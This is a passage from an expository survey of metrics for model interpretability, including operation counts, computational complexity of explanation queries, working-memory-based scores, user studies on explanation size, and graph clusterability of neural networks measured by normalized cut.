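Every network has a much higher operation count than every logistic regression. The bytecode counts would be higher, but with a similar gap. If people do worse on networks, the cause could be the extra operations or something else about networks, such as having to carry results from one page to the next. Separating these explanations would require a logistic regression with about 20 inputs, which needs about as many operations as a small network. An early version of the paper also proposed that people can no longer simulate a model once its count is high enough, and reported that the largest networks had reached that point. The networks show no clear trend, so it's hard to see where that point would be.

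The paper's 15 statistical tests compare model types with guessing or with each other, so none of them directly tests the link between the operation count and people's performance. The evidence for that link is a set of scatter plots with ellipses drawn around the points, where each point averages the people who saw the same input. The plots are enough to say that deeper paths through a tree take longer and produce more errors, but using the count to rank untested models, as Slack and colleagues hoped would be possible, would be premature.

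A fixed count also ignores shortcuts. The runtime count includes all 18 multiplications on the worksheet for a = −85 and b = −17, even though nine of them involve a weight or an activation of zero and anyone can see their result without calculating.

### Timing the code instead

A related proposal times the model instead of counting its operations. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied policies, the rules by which a program chooses its next action in a game or control task. They trained about 40,000 policies, in the form of trees, linear models and small networks, to imitate larger networks. They then measured how long each policy took to choose an action and how many bytes its code filled. They used time as a proxy for the work of following one decision and size as a proxy for the work of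 reading the whole policy.

This measure is meaningful only if the code resembles what a person would read, so Kohler and colleagues "unfolded" each policy into plain Python with every operation written out in sequence. For a linear policy that drives a car up a hill, the unfolded code has three sums of two weighted inputs, followed by comparisons that pick the largest. When they timed the ordinary library code, models of the same type got nearly the same score whatever their size. This is the problem of programming style from the previous section, and unfolding addresses it by writing every model in the same style.

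Which model came out as easier to read depended on the measure. Trees did better than networks on time, but a network could do better on size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The two measures can differ because a run through a tree skips most of its code. No people took part in the test. Kohler and colleagues treat agreement with earlier user studies as validation, but they also count the networks' advantage on size as agreement, in that case with Lipton's remark about compact networks. Since they accept either ranking, this validation can't show which measure to use.

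### Why questions about changes are harder

People in the experiment received one specific changed input, so they could in principle answer by running the model again. The defence lawyer whom Slack and colleagues imagined may need to answer a harder question, such as what smallest change to the client's details would reverse the decision. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares model types by how hard such questions are for a computer to answer. It defines one type as more interpretable than another with respect to a question if the question is computationally easier to answer for that type.

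They worked with models that take yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 or 0, and give a yes-or-no answer. The simplest of their models is the perceptron, a weighted sum with a cut-off. Take one that answers Yes when 3x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 3 is zero or more, and give it the input 1, 1, 1, for which the sum is 4 and the answer is Yes. Their four questions are these:

- Minimum change required: can flipping at most k inputs change the answer? One flip is not enough here, but flipping x₁ and x₂ brings the sum to −1.
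- Minimum sufficient reason: can k or fewer of the input values guarantee the answer, whatever the others are? Here x₁ = 1 does so alone, because the sum can't then fall below zero.
- Check sufficient reason: does a particular set of input values guarantee the answer? The value x₂ = 1 does not.
- Count completions: with some inputs fixed, how many settings of the others give Yes? With x₁ = 0, one of the four settings does.

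Barceló and colleagues studied perceptrons, multilayer ReLU networks, and decision diagrams. A decision diagram is like a decision tree, except that branches may rejoin. In the version they studied, no path tests the same input twice.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
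| Check sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A question is in PTIME, or polynomial time, if some algorithm answers it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists generally regard such questions as tractable. A question is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes, and in coNP if it can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every question in NP. Most researchers believe no such algorithm exists. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions that would still require searching for a proof even if a computer could answer every NP question instantly. #P is the counterpart of NP for counting solutions, and researchers believe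 its complete problems are harder still.

Running a multilayer network on one input is easy by this standard because the computer passes through the weights once. The task becomes hard when the computer might have to try many inputs. In a perceptron, each feature pushes the sum up or down by a fixed amount, so the computer can rank the features by how much they support the current answer and flip the top k. In a multilayer network, no such ranking exists in general because ReLU makes the effect of one feature depend on the others.

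Suppose each input to a network represents a room in a museum, with the value 1 if the room has a guard and 0 if it doesn't, and each corridor joins two rooms. A network with one hidden layer can have a node for every corridor that computes max(0, 1 − guard at one end − guard at the other), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise. The output node answers Yes only if all these activations are zero, so with no guards the answer is No. The smallest change that turns it into Yes is the smallest set of guards that puts at least one at an end of every corridor. This is the NP-complete problem called vertex cover, which Barceló and colleagues used in their proof. Checking a proposed set of guards takes one run of the network, but with 100 rooms and up to five guards, there are more than 79 million sets to check. Some algorithms avoid much of this search in particular cases, but for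 every known algorithm there are cases where the work grows rapidly with the size of the museum.

These results don't explain the 499, because participants had only one changed input to evaluate and a second run would have settled it. The results also don't match people's performance on the simpler models. Trees and perceptrons tie on the minimum change, and each is easier than the other on one of the remaining questions, but people did better with trees than with logistic regressions throughout. Complexity theory does give a reason not to use the runtime count as a measure of every kind of local understanding. The count for a fully connected network grows roughly in step with its edges, but the work of finding the smallest change can grow much faster. That work can also be trivial, as in the worksheet network, where raising input a to zero is enough to change a No to a Yes.

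The standard complexity classes can't separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the questions are already hard with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification to show that, if its levels are distinct, finding the minimum change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They did not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they noted that their analysis concerns the worst case.

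Later work has mostly extended the list of hard questions. A 2026 survey, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* by Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, still lists these classes and adds that approximation doesn't help in the worst case. Their version of the problem balances the size of the change against how closely the model's output matches the requested one. Even for networks with one hidden layer, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time. The survey also reports that decision diagrams and perceptrons lose their advantage on the minimum change if a network must also judge the changed input plausible. Artelt and colleagues still expect heuristics to produce useful explanations in practice. Almost all the results, they note, concern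 yes-or-no or categorical inputs, while the inputs on the worksheet were ordinary numbers.

Questions about a whole model can be easier to compute than questions about one decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers sets of inputs that determine a model's answer with high probability instead of certainty. For a single decision, learning one more input can lower that probability. Suppose a model with two inputs answers No only for 1, 0, and all four combinations are equally likely. For the input 1, 1 the answer is Yes. The probability of Yes is 3/4 when neither value is known, but 1/2 when only the first is known. Averaged over all four combinations, however, knowing the first value raises the chance of a match from 0.625 to 0.75, and Bassan and colleagues proved that this average never falls as inputs are added. A computer can therefore start with every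 input and discard them one at a time, keeping those it can't do without. When the average is taken over a fixed data set instead of all possible inputs, this takes polynomial time even for neural networks, while the same task for a single decision remains NP-hard. The result is a list of the inputs that matter overall, but a reader would still have to work out the mechanism.

Kohler and colleagues measured how long it takes to answer such questions for small networks. For each control task, they generated 500 random queries about whether any situation within a given range would lead the policy to a given kind of action. They then timed a verification program on the queries where the answer was no. Verification time rose steeply with both the running time and the size of the unfolded code, in line with the theory. They tested only ReLU networks because trees need different verification software,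 so the times would not have been comparable.

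## Working-memory scores and experiments on explanation size

Lalor and Guo (2022), in *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, proposed a score that takes the reader's knowledge as an input, whereas the scores described so far are the same for every reader. They call it cognitive complexity, but it is unrelated to SonarSource's metric of the same name.

The score draws on cognitive load theory, which is about how to design instruction. According to the theory, people take in new material through working memory, which can process only a few elements at a time. Long-term memory stores schemas, organised pieces of knowledge that each count as a single element in working memory, however much they contain. Someone who has a schema for taking an average does not have to think about adding and dividing.

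### From control-flow graph to score

Lalor and Guo's example is a program that works out total revenue from a list of items, each with a price and a quantity sold. The scoring has four steps:

1. Draw the program's control-flow graph, the same kind of graph that McCabe used.
2. List the schemas that a given group of readers already has.
3. Replace every part of the graph that matches a schema with one node. Drop loops that run over a whole list, since a person thinks of "all items" and doesn't go round a loop. Turn each remaining condition into a "context" attached to the nodes it affects. The result is the operation context graph.
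4. Compute a cost for each node and add up the costs.

The formula for a node n is

cost(n) = e^CL(n), where CL(n) = C(n) + P(n) + 1

C(n) is the number of contexts that apply to the node, P(n) is the number of its parents (the operations whose results it uses), and the 1 stands for the operation itself. Their sum, the cognitive load CL, is the number of things a reader must keep in mind at once at that step. Each additional thing multiplies the step's score by e, about 2.718.

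A program multiplies each price by its quantity and adds the products. For a novice who knows only addition and multiplication, these are two nodes. The multiplication has no parents and no contexts, so its score is e. The addition uses the result of the multiplication, so its score is e², and the total is about 10.1. For an expert who knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds the results, the whole program is one node with a score of e, or about 2.7.

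| Task | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all items | e + e² ≈ 10.1 | e ≈ 2.7 |
| Only items priced above $10 | e² + e³ ≈ 27.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| Only items priced above $10 that sold more than 100 | e³ + e⁴ ≈ 74.7 | e³ ≈ 20.1 |

McCabe's V would be 2, 3 and 4 for these tasks, but here each condition multiplies the total by e. The novice's score is 3.7 times the expert's in every row because the base is e, and with a base of 2 it would be 3 times. Lalor and Guo chose an exponential because cognitive load is supposed to grow faster than the number of interacting elements. They note that other nonlinear functions are possible but have no data to choose between them.

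Lalor and Guo scored two algorithms that predict how a user will rate a film. The simpler one starts from the overall average rating and adjusts it for the film and the user, and scored 172 for all readers. The other finds the most similar users and averages their ratings. It scored 360 for readers with high-school mathematics and 259 for readers who also knew vector and matrix multiplication. The scores match the common opinion that the simpler algorithm is easier to interpret, but almost any count of steps would too. Lalor and Guo also suggest that regulators could set a maximum score, for example for loan decisions that affect people with a high-school education. That would be premature, because nobody has compared the score with readers' performance.

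### A neural network read by a novice and an expert

Lalor and Guo state that their score works for any algorithm, including deep neural networks, and that a more expert reader never gets a higher score than a less expert one. To prove the second claim, they argue that an additional schema merges nodes, which leaves fewer nodes and so a lower score. But a node's contribution to the score rises exponentially with its number of parents, and a merged node can have more parents than either of the nodes it replaces.

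A single node in the second hidden layer of the worksheet network shows how this can go wrong. A novice might work through it by multiplying and adding two numbers at a time, while an expert might treat "weighted sum, bias and ReLU" as one operation. The expert's score should be lower, and it is when the node has three incoming edges, but with four it is already higher.

| Incoming edges | Novice, step by step | Expert, one operation |
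|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5e² + 2e³ ≈ 77 | e⁴ ≈ 55 |
| 4 | 6e² + 3e³ ≈ 105 | e⁵ ≈ 148 |
| 100 | 102e² + 99e³ ≈ 2,742 | e¹⁰¹ ≈ 7 × 10⁴³ |

Nodes with 100 incoming edges are common in real networks. We could fix the score by letting the expert use whichever version takes less working memory, but Lalor and Guo assume that readers always use the highest-level schema they have.

An expert might also treat a whole layer as one operation, as programmers do when they write it as a matrix multiplication. The worksheet network then has three nodes in a row and scores e + 2e² ≈ 17.5, compared with 3e + 4e⁴ ≈ 226.5 when each network node is one operation. The score of 17.5 would be the same for layers of any width. For someone with a schema for running the entire network, the score would be e, the minimum. It would be at or near that minimum for Lillicrap and Kording on the image classifiers they said they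 did not understand. The score improves on V by taking account of how familiar a procedure is, but it does not reflect what the weights have learned.

### Seven items, or four

The idea that working memory has a small, fixed capacity is usually traced to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. Each item is a chunk, which can contain a lot of information. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of CIAFBINSA, which is nine items to someone who sees only letters but three to someone who recognises the CIA, the FBI and the NSA.

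The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that people hold only about four chunks, not Miller's seven, when they can't rehearse the items or group them into larger ones. On this view, some of Miller's seven came from rehearsal and grouping. Miller's point that capacity depends on what the reader already knows survived this revision, and it matters more for structural metrics than the lower number does. A metric that counts nodes ignores this knowledge, so it would count nine letters the same way whether or not the reader recognizes them as the abbreviations of three agencies.

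Neither number sets a maximum size for an understandable model. The limit applies to what a person holds in mind at one moment, and someone studying a diagram can look back at it or write down intermediate results, as the participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment did on their worksheets. Researchers sometimes cite the limit more loosely. In *Neural Interpretable Reasoning*, Barbiero, Marra and colleagues (2025) write that people can typically handle only around 7 ± 2 variables at once, and conclude that a system should present a constant number of variables to its user. Their own example is more careful. They imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. The thermostat is easy to use because each day's decision involves one knob, even though the total is far above any memory limit.

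Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025) apply the same reasoning to software metrics in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, a position paper with no experiment. They interpret cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's measures and SonarSource's metric as estimates of memory load, because a reader has to keep track of paths, operands or nested conditions. They also suggest that closely related elements must be in working memory together, which is the assumption behind P(n) in Lalor and Guo's formula. If working-memory capacity is fixed, we might expect difficulty to rise sharply once a step exceeds it, but Lalor and Guo's exponential has no such threshold.

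### Costs set by the observer

A complexity measure can also depend on what each reader finds complex. In *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025) describe a model as a diagram of basic blocks. An observer assigns each kind of block a positive number for the stress of dealing with it, and the model's complexity is the sum of these numbers over all the blocks in the diagram. One model explains another for that observer if its outputs are close enough to the other's and its complexity is no greater. If the observer can't see inside a model at all, its complexity is infinite.

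An observer who counts 1 for every parameter would give the worksheet network a complexity of 25. One who counts 1 for every nonlinear function and 0 for weighted sums would give it 7, for six ReLUs and the output function. Colombini and colleagues applied both rules to models that recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 small images.

| Model | Parameters | Nonlinear functions | Accuracy |
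|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 228,010 | 37,578 | 97.8% |
| Fully connected, 40 hidden nodes | 31,810 | 50 | 96.3% |
| Fully connected, no hidden layer | 7,850 | 10 | 91.8% |
| Pattern matcher, 170 patterns | 1,710 | 180 | 95.3% |

The pattern matcher looks for 170 small cut-outs from the training images and bases its answer on how well each one matches. It is about 19 times simpler than the network with 40 hidden nodes when measured by parameters, but nearly four times more complex when measured by nonlinear functions. Its 1,710 parameters are the weights and biases that combine the matches, and don't include the pixels of the cut-outs. Leaving out the pixels may be fair if a person sees each cut-out as one shape, but someone checking the model would still have to look at 170 pictures.

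A plain sum also ignores how the blocks are connected. Rearranging the same blocks so that one step depends on ten earlier results would leave this complexity unchanged, but would greatly increase Lalor and Guo's score. Only data from readers could show which measure is more accurate. Colombini and colleagues chose the value assigned to each kind of block themselves, without testing any observers. Their definition also allows measured values, such as the number of seconds each kind of block takes to read.

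### Seconds per line and per new concept

Lage and colleagues produced something close to such a list. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw explanations of what an imaginary alien would like to eat, or which medicine it needed, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The explanations were decision sets, which are lists of rules with a condition on the left and a result on the right. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables if the alien was calm, or if it was rainy and the alien was grumpy.

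Participants answered three kinds of question. In simulation they worked out a recommendation from the rules, and in verification they checked one that was given. In the counterfactual task they said whether changing one fact would change the correctness of a recommendation. Three separate experiments varied the explanation:

- Its size, from 2 to 10 lines and from 2 to 5 terms in each result.
- The number of new concepts, from 1 to 5. A concept was a combination of conditions that recurred in the rules. It either had a name and a line of its own, or stood written out wherever it was needed.
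- The number of times each condition appeared, from 2 to 5.

The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers.

| One more of these | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Term in each result | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| New concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Appearance of each condition | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both settings, and the effect of repeated conditions in neither. The effects of lines and terms were significant in only one. (The text names the food setting, but the p-values in the accompanying table point to medicine.)

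Some of the gap between six seconds and one comes from how the experiments were designed. Lage and colleagues made every concept necessary for the answer, so the six seconds measure work that participants had to do. In the size experiment, participants could scan for the rule that applied and ignore the rest, so the one second partly measures time spent searching past rules they didn't need. This is Lipton's distinction between work per prediction and total size, and it suggests that an extra part in a model creates much less work for a reader who can tell that the part doesn't matter for the case at hand.

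People took longer to answer when concepts were named and defined separately than when the conditions were written out within the rules, by about 13 seconds in the medicine setting and 8 seconds in the food setting. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan. They call these concepts "cognitive chunks", but a newly defined combination isn't yet a chunk in Miller's sense, because the reader still has to learn it. They also mention earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes sped up simulation. Naming a group of nodes in a network may likewise help only readers who already know the concept, or who use the name often enough to learn it.

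None of the changes to the explanations had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The clearest sign of an effect came from lengthening the result from two terms to five, which lowered the estimated odds of a correct answer by about a third, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Lage and colleagues think the difficulty showed up as longer response times instead, because participants had been told to put accuracy first and speed second. Only 367 of the 900 participants remained in the analysis, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already do the task.

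In the size experiment, the kind of question affected accuracy more than any difference in size did. The odds of answering a counterfactual question correctly were about a quarter of those for a simulation question in the medicine setting, and a fifth in the food setting. The comparison favours simulation somewhat, because any combination of correct categories counted as a right answer to a simulation question. Still, the result agrees with Slack and colleagues' finding that people have more trouble with a change to the input than with the original input.

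An earlier version of this research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported similar results. Longer explanations and new concepts increased response time but had much smaller effects on accuracy. Accuracy tended to fall with length, but may have risen slightly with the number of new concepts.

### Two coefficients or eight

People in those experiments could follow rules to a definite answer, whereas *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people on estimation. Participants guessed what a model would predict for the price of a New York apartment, then saw the prediction and estimated the price themselves. The model was a linear regression that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Half of the participants who had a model saw its coefficients,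 and the others saw a black box. All of them saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction, so differences between groups could come only from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model, and the second had 750 and used lower apartment prices. In both, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. The paper's test statistics imply an advantage over the average of the other groups of roughly 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second, measured on participants' average errors. This is a large effect on accuracy, whereas Lage and colleagues found none. A plausible reason for the difference is that few people will multiply and add eight numbers for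 every apartment when a rough guess is allowed, while a rule list can be followed exactly.

People who saw all eight coefficients did worse than every other group, including those who saw none. Their own price estimates were also the least accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned the analysis that showed the first result, but that result appeared in both experiments. A structural metric can't represent it, because the metric scores the model and not the decision to show it. A patient reader with a calculator could work through eight coefficients, but they evidently burdened people who wanted a quick estimate.

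People understood the small model better but did not use it better. They followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of the eight-feature black box, although on average they would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged. They also had trouble noticing mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. This difference came from showing the coefficients rather than from the number of features.

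Two further experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors better than similar participants had in the earlier experiment. In the other, a note pointed out apartments with unusual features, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. A person can therefore simulate a model well and still overlook a case where it is obviously wrong.

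### When the size stays the same

In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied packing problems, in which a computer places items of different sizes into bins of limited capacity. They kept the size of the solutions roughly constant and varied the arrangement. Often several solutions are equally good. For example, items of size 6, 4, 3 and 3 fill bins of size 10 and 6 perfectly as 6 + 4 and 3 + 3, or as 4 + 3 + 3 and 6. Each problem in the study had four to six bins and seven to nine items. After solving seven problems themselves, 73 participants saw pairs of equally good solutions and chose the one in each pair that was easier to understand.

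The researchers had defined three measures of complexity and registered their predictions in advance. The first counts how many placements differ from those of a greedy method that fills the largest bin first, using the largest items that fit. The second is higher for bins whose contents are hard to take in at a glance, such as many items in a half-full bin. The third measures how far the display is from being sorted by size. For each increase of one standard deviation in a solution's relative complexity, people were less likely to choose it, by 7.6 percentage points for the greedy-method measure, 5.7 for bin contents and 8.8 for sorting.

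Both solutions in a pair involve the same bins and items, so counting them could not have predicted these preferences. The preference for greedy solutions also fits schema theory, since a person who packs bins that way can recognise the pattern. But the three measures together explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. The evidence from response times was also weak, since people decided only about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference on the greedy measure, and the other two measures had no reliable effect. The study asked people which solution seemed easier to understand but did not test whether they understood it. In Lage and colleagues' experiments, difficulty ratings did follow response times, but those participants earned more per hour when they finished quickly and may have liked short explanations for that reason.

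### Larger models and neural circuits

All these experiments used explanations that are tiny compared with most neural networks, with about ten rules, eight coefficients or nine items in six bins. The networks on Slack and colleagues' worksheets had a few dozen weights at most. We can't extend the results to thousands of nodes by multiplying, say, one second by the number of lines, because people change their approach when there is too much to read. The apartment experiments suggest they did so with only eight numbers. Lage and colleagues also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret than smaller ones, so the direction of the effect isn't certain in every case.

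There may not yet be an experiment that tests how well people understand neural circuits of different sizes. Circuit studies with human participants have measured other things. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), 33 participants rated circuits extracted from image-recognition networks. The average scores, out of 5, were 3.65 for how well a circuit related to the image, 4.0 for diversity and 4.45 for how typical its examples were. In a comparison with an older method, 70% of participants agreed that the new circuits captured more meaningful and diverse connections. These opinions about quality don't show whether a circuit of 50 nodes is harder to understand than one of 10.

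The nearest evidence on graph size comes from research on drawing graphs. *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025), a survey of 59 user studies, describes an experiment by Ware and Mitchell in which people traced paths through graphs in stereoscopic 3D and made more errors as the graphs grew. Even in this field, the graphs tested had a median of only 120 nodes. Tracing a path through a drawing is also closer to simulating a model than to understanding it.

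## Graph clustering as a measure of separable parts

A person may be able to read a graph in parts when it is too large to read at once. If a network of 1,800 nodes split into twelve groups with very few connections between them, a person could study one group at a time and then work out how the groups fit together. Filan, Casper and colleagues measured how close ordinary trained networks come to this in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021). Their clusters are groups of nodes, whereas some other metrics group activation patterns.

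*Branch Specialization*, an article on Distill, describes networks whose layers divide into parallel branches and reports that related functions tend to gather in the same branch. It also presents evidence that such groups exist in networks without branches, where a person inspecting the network would have to find them.

### Cohesion and coupling

Software engineers use two properties to judge how well a program divides into parts. Cohesion is how closely the contents of one part belong together, and coupling is how much different parts depend on each other. Habibullah, Garcia Diaz and colleagues describe a common measure of each in *Maintainability Definition, Scoping, and Measurement for Machine Learning Systems*. The coupling of a class (a unit of code) is the number of other classes linked to it by shared functions or variables. Its cohesion is the fraction of pairs of its functions that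 are linked by shared variables, directly or through another function. If functions A and B share a variable and B and C share another, all three pairs are linked and cohesion is 1. Adding an unrelated function D makes six pairs, of which three are linked, so cohesion falls to 0.5.

Habibullah and colleagues adapted both measures to machine-learning software by also counting links through data files and models. They treat a trained network only as a file that code depends on, so its weights don't affect the scores.

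In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied the same terms inside convolutional networks, which process images with kernels, small groups of weights that each detect a local pattern. An extra component, trained along with the network, selects the kernels relevant to each image. The overlap between two sets of kernels is the number they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} have an overlap of 2/4 = 0.5. The cohesion of a category such as "cat" is the average overlap between the kernel sets of two cat images. The coupling between "cat" and "dog" is the overlap between the two categories' kernel sets. Training rewards high cohesion and low coupling along with correct answers.

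On two standard networks and two image collections with ten categories each, cohesion averaged 0.96 and coupling 0.24, while accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.3%. A network with ordinary training also had high cohesion, but it used most of its kernels for every image, so its coupling was high too. The kernels for one category made up about a fifth of the network, so a person interested in only that category would have much less to inspect. The kernels for all ten categories made up 83%, so a person who wanted to understand the whole network would still have to inspect most of it. Qi and colleagues wanted developers to be able to reuse part of a network without running the rest, and did not test whether the parts were easier to understand.

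### The normalized cut

Filan and colleagues used a measure that resembles coupling and cohesion but does not come from software engineering. Shi and Malik proposed the normalized cut, or n-cut, in 2000 as a way of dividing images into regions. For a neural network, the graph has an edge wherever there is a non-zero weight, and the edge's weight is the size of that number without its sign. Direction and biases play no part. A node's degree is the total weight of its edges, and a cluster's volume is the total degree of its nodes. The definition is then

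n-cut = sum over all clusters of (weight of edges leaving the cluster / volume of the cluster)

An example six-node network has inputs a and b, hidden nodes c and d, and outputs e and f. The edges a-c, c-e, b-d and d-f have weight 4, and the edges a-d, b-c, c-f and d-e have weight 1. The hidden nodes have degree 10 and the others have degree 5.

| Split | Weight crossing | Volume of each cluster | N-cut |
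|---|---|---|---|
| {a, c, e} and {b, d, f} | 4 | 20 | 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4 |
| {a, b, c} and {d, e, f} | 10 | 20 | 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.0 |

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives a more intuitive figure, which we can call the outgoing share. If we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its nodes with probability in proportion to edge weight, the outgoing share is the chance that the edge leads out of the cluster. It is 20% for the split that follows the strong edges and 50% for the other.

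Unlike cyclomatic complexity, the n-cut depends on the values of the weights. For example, every edge of node j in the worksheet network has zero weight, so the node drops out of the graph.

### Spectral clustering step by step

Finding the split with the lowest n-cut is an NP-hard problem, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a faster method that finds a good split but not always the best one. For k clusters it works as follows:

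1. Build the normalized Laplacian. This is a matrix that takes one number per node and replaces each number with the difference between it and the weighted average of the neighbours' numbers.
2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a set of numbers for which every difference is the same multiple of the node's own number, and that multiple is the eigenvalue. When it is small, strongly connected nodes have similar numbers.
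3. Give each node k coordinates, namely its numbers in the k eigenvectors.
4. Group the nodes with k-means, a procedure that places k centres, assigns each node to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its nodes, and repeats until the groups settle.

In the six-node graph, if every node has the number 1, each node's number equals the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers, so the smallest eigenvalue is 0. The next eigenvector gives 1 to a, c and e and −1 to b, d and f. The weighted average of a's neighbours is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, which differs from a's own number by 0.4. At every node, the difference is 0.4 times the node's own number, so the eigenvalue is 0.4. The coordinates are (1, 1) for a, c and e and (1, −1) for b, d and f, so k-means separates the two groups. No split into two clusters can have an n-cut below the sum of the two smallest eigenvalues,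 which is 0.4. This split has an n-cut of 0.4, so it is the best possible split into two clusters.

### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

A network with many zero weights is easier to cut into clusters than a dense one, whatever it has learned. To control for this, Filan and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values the same, and clustered the shuffled network. They usually did this 50 times per network and checked whether the trained network had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy.

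The main test used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, divided into 12 clusters. Pruning removed 90% of the weights in some networks. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. The table also includes convolutional networks, including two trained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs, and VGG and Inception are families of convolutional networks.

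| Network | N-cut | Outgoing share | N-cut of shuffled copies | Beat all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 84% | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 9.97 | 83% | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with pruning | 8.88 | 74% | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 70% | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruning | 10.46 | 87% | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
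| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 53% | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 65% | 8.21 | p = 0.01 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 24% | 2.94 | p = 0.02 |

Training produced some clustering in the fully connected networks. The pruned ones had n-cuts nearly ten standard deviations below the average of their shuffled copies. But they were only 3% lower, or 10% with dropout, and even in the best case about 70% of the weight attached to a typical cluster led out of it. A person reading one cluster at a time would keep having to look at the others. An earlier version of the research, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, called image networks "often highly clusterable",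 which fits the comparison with shuffled copies better than it fits the share of weight leading out of each cluster.

Inception-V3 has by far the lowest n-cut in the table, but its shuffled copies score almost the same. The network has parallel branches by design, and shuffling leaves them in place, so nearly all of the separation comes from the architecture.

Dropout unexpectedly lowered the n-cut of fully connected networks, with and without pruning, which means it increased clustering. According to the 2020 version, one might expect dropout to reduce clustering, because a node that can't rely on any one input should spread its weight over many.

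Filan and colleagues also tried to train clusterable networks by adding a penalty on the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues. In small pruned networks, this lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and seven out of ten networks had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, compared with four out of ten without the penalty. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, an increase of more than half in the number of errors, although they wrote that little accuracy was lost. Without pruning, accuracy held up and the n-cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93, but shuffled copies of the penalised networks had an even lower n-cut of 8.14.

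A method that takes less computation did at least as well on fully connected networks. Before training, it gives each hidden node one of ten random tags, then strengthens the weights between nodes with the same tag and weakens the rest. After training on MNIST and pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffled copies, with no loss of accuracy. Their outgoing share was still 48%. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

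### Low cuts without meaningful parts

Some shuffled networks had very low n-cuts, even though shuffling destroys what the network has learned. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST with L1 regularization, which penalizes the total size of the weights, and then pruned them. The trained networks had an average n-cut of 10.06, while their shuffled copies averaged 2.72, probably because shuffling left small groups of nodes almost disconnected. The n-cut divides each cluster's outgoing weight by its volume to discourage tiny clusters, but a pair of nodes connected only to each other has no outgoing weight, so it adds nothing to the total however small its volume. Some networks trained with L2 regularization, which penalizes the squares of the weights, had the same problem. Filan and colleagues discarded those with near-zero n-cuts and trained replacements, because they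 thought such scores misrepresented the bulk of the network.

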